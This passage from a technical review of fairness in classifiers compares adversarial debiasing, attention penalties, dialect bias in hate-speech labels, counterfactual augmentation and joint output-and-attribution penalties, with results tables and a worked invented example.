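| Training | Comments: accuracy | Outcome gap | Overlap | Reviews: accuracy | Outcome gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3% | 0.192 | 0.740 | 93.6% | 0.194 | 0.775 |
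| Resampled data | 84.8% | 0.163 | 0.747 | 92.9% | 0.184 | 0.768 |
| Adversarial | 79.2% | 0.030 | 0.712 | 76.2% | 0.074 | 0.727 |
| Adversarial and penalty | 76.1% | 0.033 | 0.590 | 72.4% | 0.082 | 0.554 |

The book reviews are a useful test because most of them contain no word that reveals the reviewer's gender, so a penalty on sensitive tokens would have almost nothing to act on. The adversary produced nearly all of the reduction in outcome gaps. Adding the attention penalty changed the overlap, but outcome gaps rose slightly and accuracy fell by another three or four points. The paper acknowledges that the penalty cannot guarantee fair outcomes, since the layers after attention may still use the biased patterns. It reports no results for the penalty alone.

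The paper treats an overlap of 0.5 as the benchmark for no indirect bias, which seems too generous. If the two models ranked words independently, the expected overlap at a fraction k would be about k / (2 − k), and the area under that curve is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39. By this standard, even the penalised models attended to many of the same words as the helper. Some overlap may be legitimate, because words that reveal the group can also be relevant to the label.

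Equal outcomes are a questionable target for the comments, too. In that dataset, the share of comments labelled toxic differed between the groups by about 20 percentage points. A classifier that agreed with every label would therefore have an outcome gap of about 0.20, and a classifier could reach a gap of zero only by getting some labels wrong.

### Dialect

Dialect is harder still, because no particular word names the group. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied classifiers that wrongly flag tweets written in African American English (AAE). They cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found false positive rates as high as 46% for AAE. Xia and colleagues' own examples include a harmless tweet about being hungry and needing a shower.

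The bias begins with the labels. Annotators are more likely to call a comment abusive if it is in African American English, but Sap and colleagues found that they are less likely to do so when they know the dialect and the writer's likely race. The classifier then learns to associate ordinary features of the dialect with abuse. A penalty would have to cover much of the dialect's everyday vocabulary and spelling.

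Xia and colleagues used an adversary instead. They first trained a small recurrent network to detect abuse in the usual way. They then alternated between training the adversary to recognise AAE from the network's internal representation of a tweet, and training the network with the loss

loss = 0.05 × task loss + 0.95 × adversary's distance from 0.5

The last term is lowest when the adversary gives each tweet a 50% chance of being in AAE. No dataset had human labels for both dialect and abuse, so an automatic classifier supplied the dialect labels. The table shows the percentage of harmless AAE tweets that each model flagged. The separate set has 20,000 AAE tweets, all of which Xia and colleagues assumed to be harmless.

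| Training data | Test tweets | Flagged as offensive: ordinary | Adversarial | Flagged as hate: ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same source | 20.9 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 tweets | Separate set | 16.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 25,000 tweets | Same source | 38.3 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 25,000 tweets | Separate set | 23.7 | 24.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

False alarms fell modestly with the larger training set, where accuracy dropped by less than a point, but rose with the smaller one. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the smaller dataset's AAE test tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. But the results on the 20,000 separate tweets also got slightly worse, which a small sample can't explain. If the training labels were as skewed, dialect would have predicted them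 very well, and training would have strongly favoured keeping dialect information in the network.

The adversary did not remove all the information about dialect either. Its accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points during training, and pushing further sharply reduced the accuracy of abuse detection. These recurrent networks are long out of date, but the problem with the labels does not depend on the model, because removing dialect from a representation doesn't correct the label on a harmless tweet that an annotator marked as abusive.

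### Equal treatment with unequal errors

Individual and group measures of fairness can move in opposite directions even when a method works as intended. In Wang and colleagues' tests on race, BERT's individual unfairness fell from 3.17 points to 0.50 with counterfactual data augmentation, while the disparity in false negatives rose from 10.0 to 18.5 and the disparity in false positives rose from 0.5 to 5.9.

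This happened with more than one model. Wang and colleagues tested augmentation on two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa and on two datasets, giving eight comparisons for race. Individual unfairness fell in all eight, the disparity in false positives rose in all eight, and the disparity in false negatives rose in seven. The pattern is weaker for gender. On Civil Comments, the disparity in false negatives fell for three of the four models.

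The invented counts below show how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments about each of two groups, A and B, and that people use harsher language when they write about A. One classifier ignores the group's name and flags any comment with harsh language. The other also flags harsh language, but it raises the score of any comment that names B, which pushes some milder comments over the threshold.

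| Invented counts | Toxic, caught | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either classifier | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Group B, name ignored | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Group B, name raises the score | 70 | 30 | 18 | 82 |

The classifier that ignores the name has no individual unfairness, because replacing A with B never changes its output. But it misses 50% of the toxic comments about B and 20% of those about A, a disparity of 30 points, and its false positive rates differ by 10 points. The classifier that uses the name gives different outputs when the names are swapped, but its disparities are only 10 points for missed toxic comments and 2 points for false positives. It is also more accurate, at 78% against 75%.

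Abuse of B is milder in tone here, and the name crudely corrects for that. Removing it exposes a difference that was already in the comments. The same may have happened with augmentation, although Wang and colleagues report only the size of the disparities, not which group had more errors.

The conflict does not always arise. If comments about two groups were alike apart from the names, a classifier that ignored the names would have equal error rates for both groups. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022), a paper on auditing classifiers after deployment, cites earlier work in which augmentation also did well on group measures. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compares methods aimed at equal outcomes for groups with methods aimed at equal treatment of swapped texts. Each kind of method reduced bias on the measure it targeted but not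 necessarily on others, while combining the two kinds reduced bias on both.

### Penalising output gaps and attribution gaps together

If neither kind of fairness guarantees the other, training can penalise both kinds of gap. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, did this for medical images. Their argument concerns a network whose last layer is linear, so that its score is a sum of contributions from D internal features:

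score = w₁z₁ + … + w_D z_D + b

Take all the patients with the same diagnosis and compare one group's average score with the average for everyone. Because the score is a sum, the gap in scores equals the sum of the gaps in the contributions. Some of those gaps may be positive and others negative. If one feature contributes 0.6 more for the group than for patients overall and another contributes 0.5 less, the output gap is only 0.1, although the contributions differ by 1.1 in total. Özbulak and colleagues call the hidden share the cancellation ratio:

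cancellation ratio = 1 − output gap / attribution gap

In this example it is 1 − 0.1/1.1 = 0.91. Their loss penalises both gaps, each averaged over every combination of group and correct label:

loss = task loss + λ₁ × output gap + λ₂ × attribution gap / D

They trained 960 models to detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma. The protected attribute was gender for skin lesions and race for glaucoma. They tested three existing output penalties, each with and without the attribution penalty. The table compares the fairest model of each kind whose accuracy stayed close to that of the most accurate ordinary model. The error gap measures how much the groups' true positive and false positive rates differ, in percentage points.

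| Task | Output penalty | Error gap: output only | Error gap: both | Change in balanced accuracy | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | −0.14 | 0.74 to 0.35 |
| Skin | Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | −0.40 | 0.63 to 0.45 |
| Skin | DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | +0.04 | 0.78 to 0.44 |
| Glaucoma | MeanEodd | 8.30 | 6.09 | +0.38 | 0.73 to 0.46 |
| Glaucoma | Fairret | 8.34 | 7.17 | +0.30 | 0.68 to 0.29 |
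| Glaucoma | DiffEodd | 7.20 | 6.55 | +0.22 | 0.83 to 0.44 |

Adding the attribution penalty reduced the error gap in all six comparisons, by 9% to 39%, with almost no change in accuracy. A summary measure of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness also improved in all six, by 1.5% to 10.6%.

Some of this advantage may come from having more models to choose from. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths for each output penalty alone but 25 combinations for each joint version, and they picked the fairest models using the test data. The best of 25 tends to beat the best of five even if the extra penalty does nothing. The paper's confidence intervals don't correct for this. Özbulak and colleagues also trained models with the attribution penalty alone but give no separate figures for them, so it is unclear how much the output penalty contributes.

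The cancellation argument also has a weakness, because internal features have no natural units. A network can rotate its representation and its final weights together without changing any score, and under one such rotation a single feature accounts for the whole score and the cancellation ratio is exactly zero. A high ratio may therefore reflect how the network arranges its features more than how it treats patients.

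The argument is stronger for text because the contributions can belong to individual words. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the toxicity logit for "Muslim" and subtracts 1 for "mosque", and every comment about Muslims in the test set contains both words. The group's average score would look fair, but "I am Muslim" would score 1 too high. A penalty on the attribution score of "Muslim" would detect this error, which a penalty on output gaps alone would miss.

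A joint penalty for a toxicity classifier could penalise both the attribution on the sensitive tokens and the gap between groups' average scores on comments with the same label. The score gap is necessary because attribution gaps are a poor guide to errors, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried to choose the fairest model. Özbulak and colleagues tested only two medical tasks, so it is not yet known whether the combination helps with identity words.

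### Whether a fair classifier should ignore the group

Grabowicz and colleagues argue that a model should remove the influence of the protected attribute and preserve the influence of everything else. They base this on US law, which often forbids using race or gender in decisions such as hiring. The law also restricts practices that affect groups unequally, unless there is a business necessity. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where a smaller share of women than men got in because women applied to departments with lower admission rates. The process was legal, and on this view a model of it may use the choice of department even though that choice is related to gender.

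The opposing view is that ignoring the protected attribute can preserve an unfair outcome, and Grabowicz and colleagues' own simulations offer some support for it. When past decisions were discriminatory, methods that used the attribute did relatively well because they could counteract the discrimination directly. The same methods introduced discrimination in the other direction and lost accuracy when past decisions were fair but a relevant feature correlated with the group.

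The answer depends partly on why the groups differ in the data, which a model can't learn from the data alone. If annotators mark 97% of AAE tweets as toxic, the figure could reflect their prejudice, the way researchers collected the tweets, or both. Equalising error rates against those labels would not help people whose harmless tweets were labelled toxic.

The legal analogy has the same weakness as Greco and colleagues' comparison with lending, because a toxicity classifier judges comments, not applicants. Missing a toxic comment can also harm different people than flagging a harmless one. In the invented example, using the name of group B catches 20 more toxic comments, which protects the people they target, but it also flags 8 more harmless ones, many perhaps written by members of B.

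For that classifier, ignoring the name is still the better starting point. The classifier recognises only harsh language, and letting the name raise the score would hide that fault without fixing it. More training examples of mildly worded abuse, with carefully checked labels, could help it catch more abusive comments about B without raising the score of "I am B". If such examples are not available, the operator could lower the threshold for comments about B. This would have a similar effect to using the name, but the operator could see the trade-off and adjust it.
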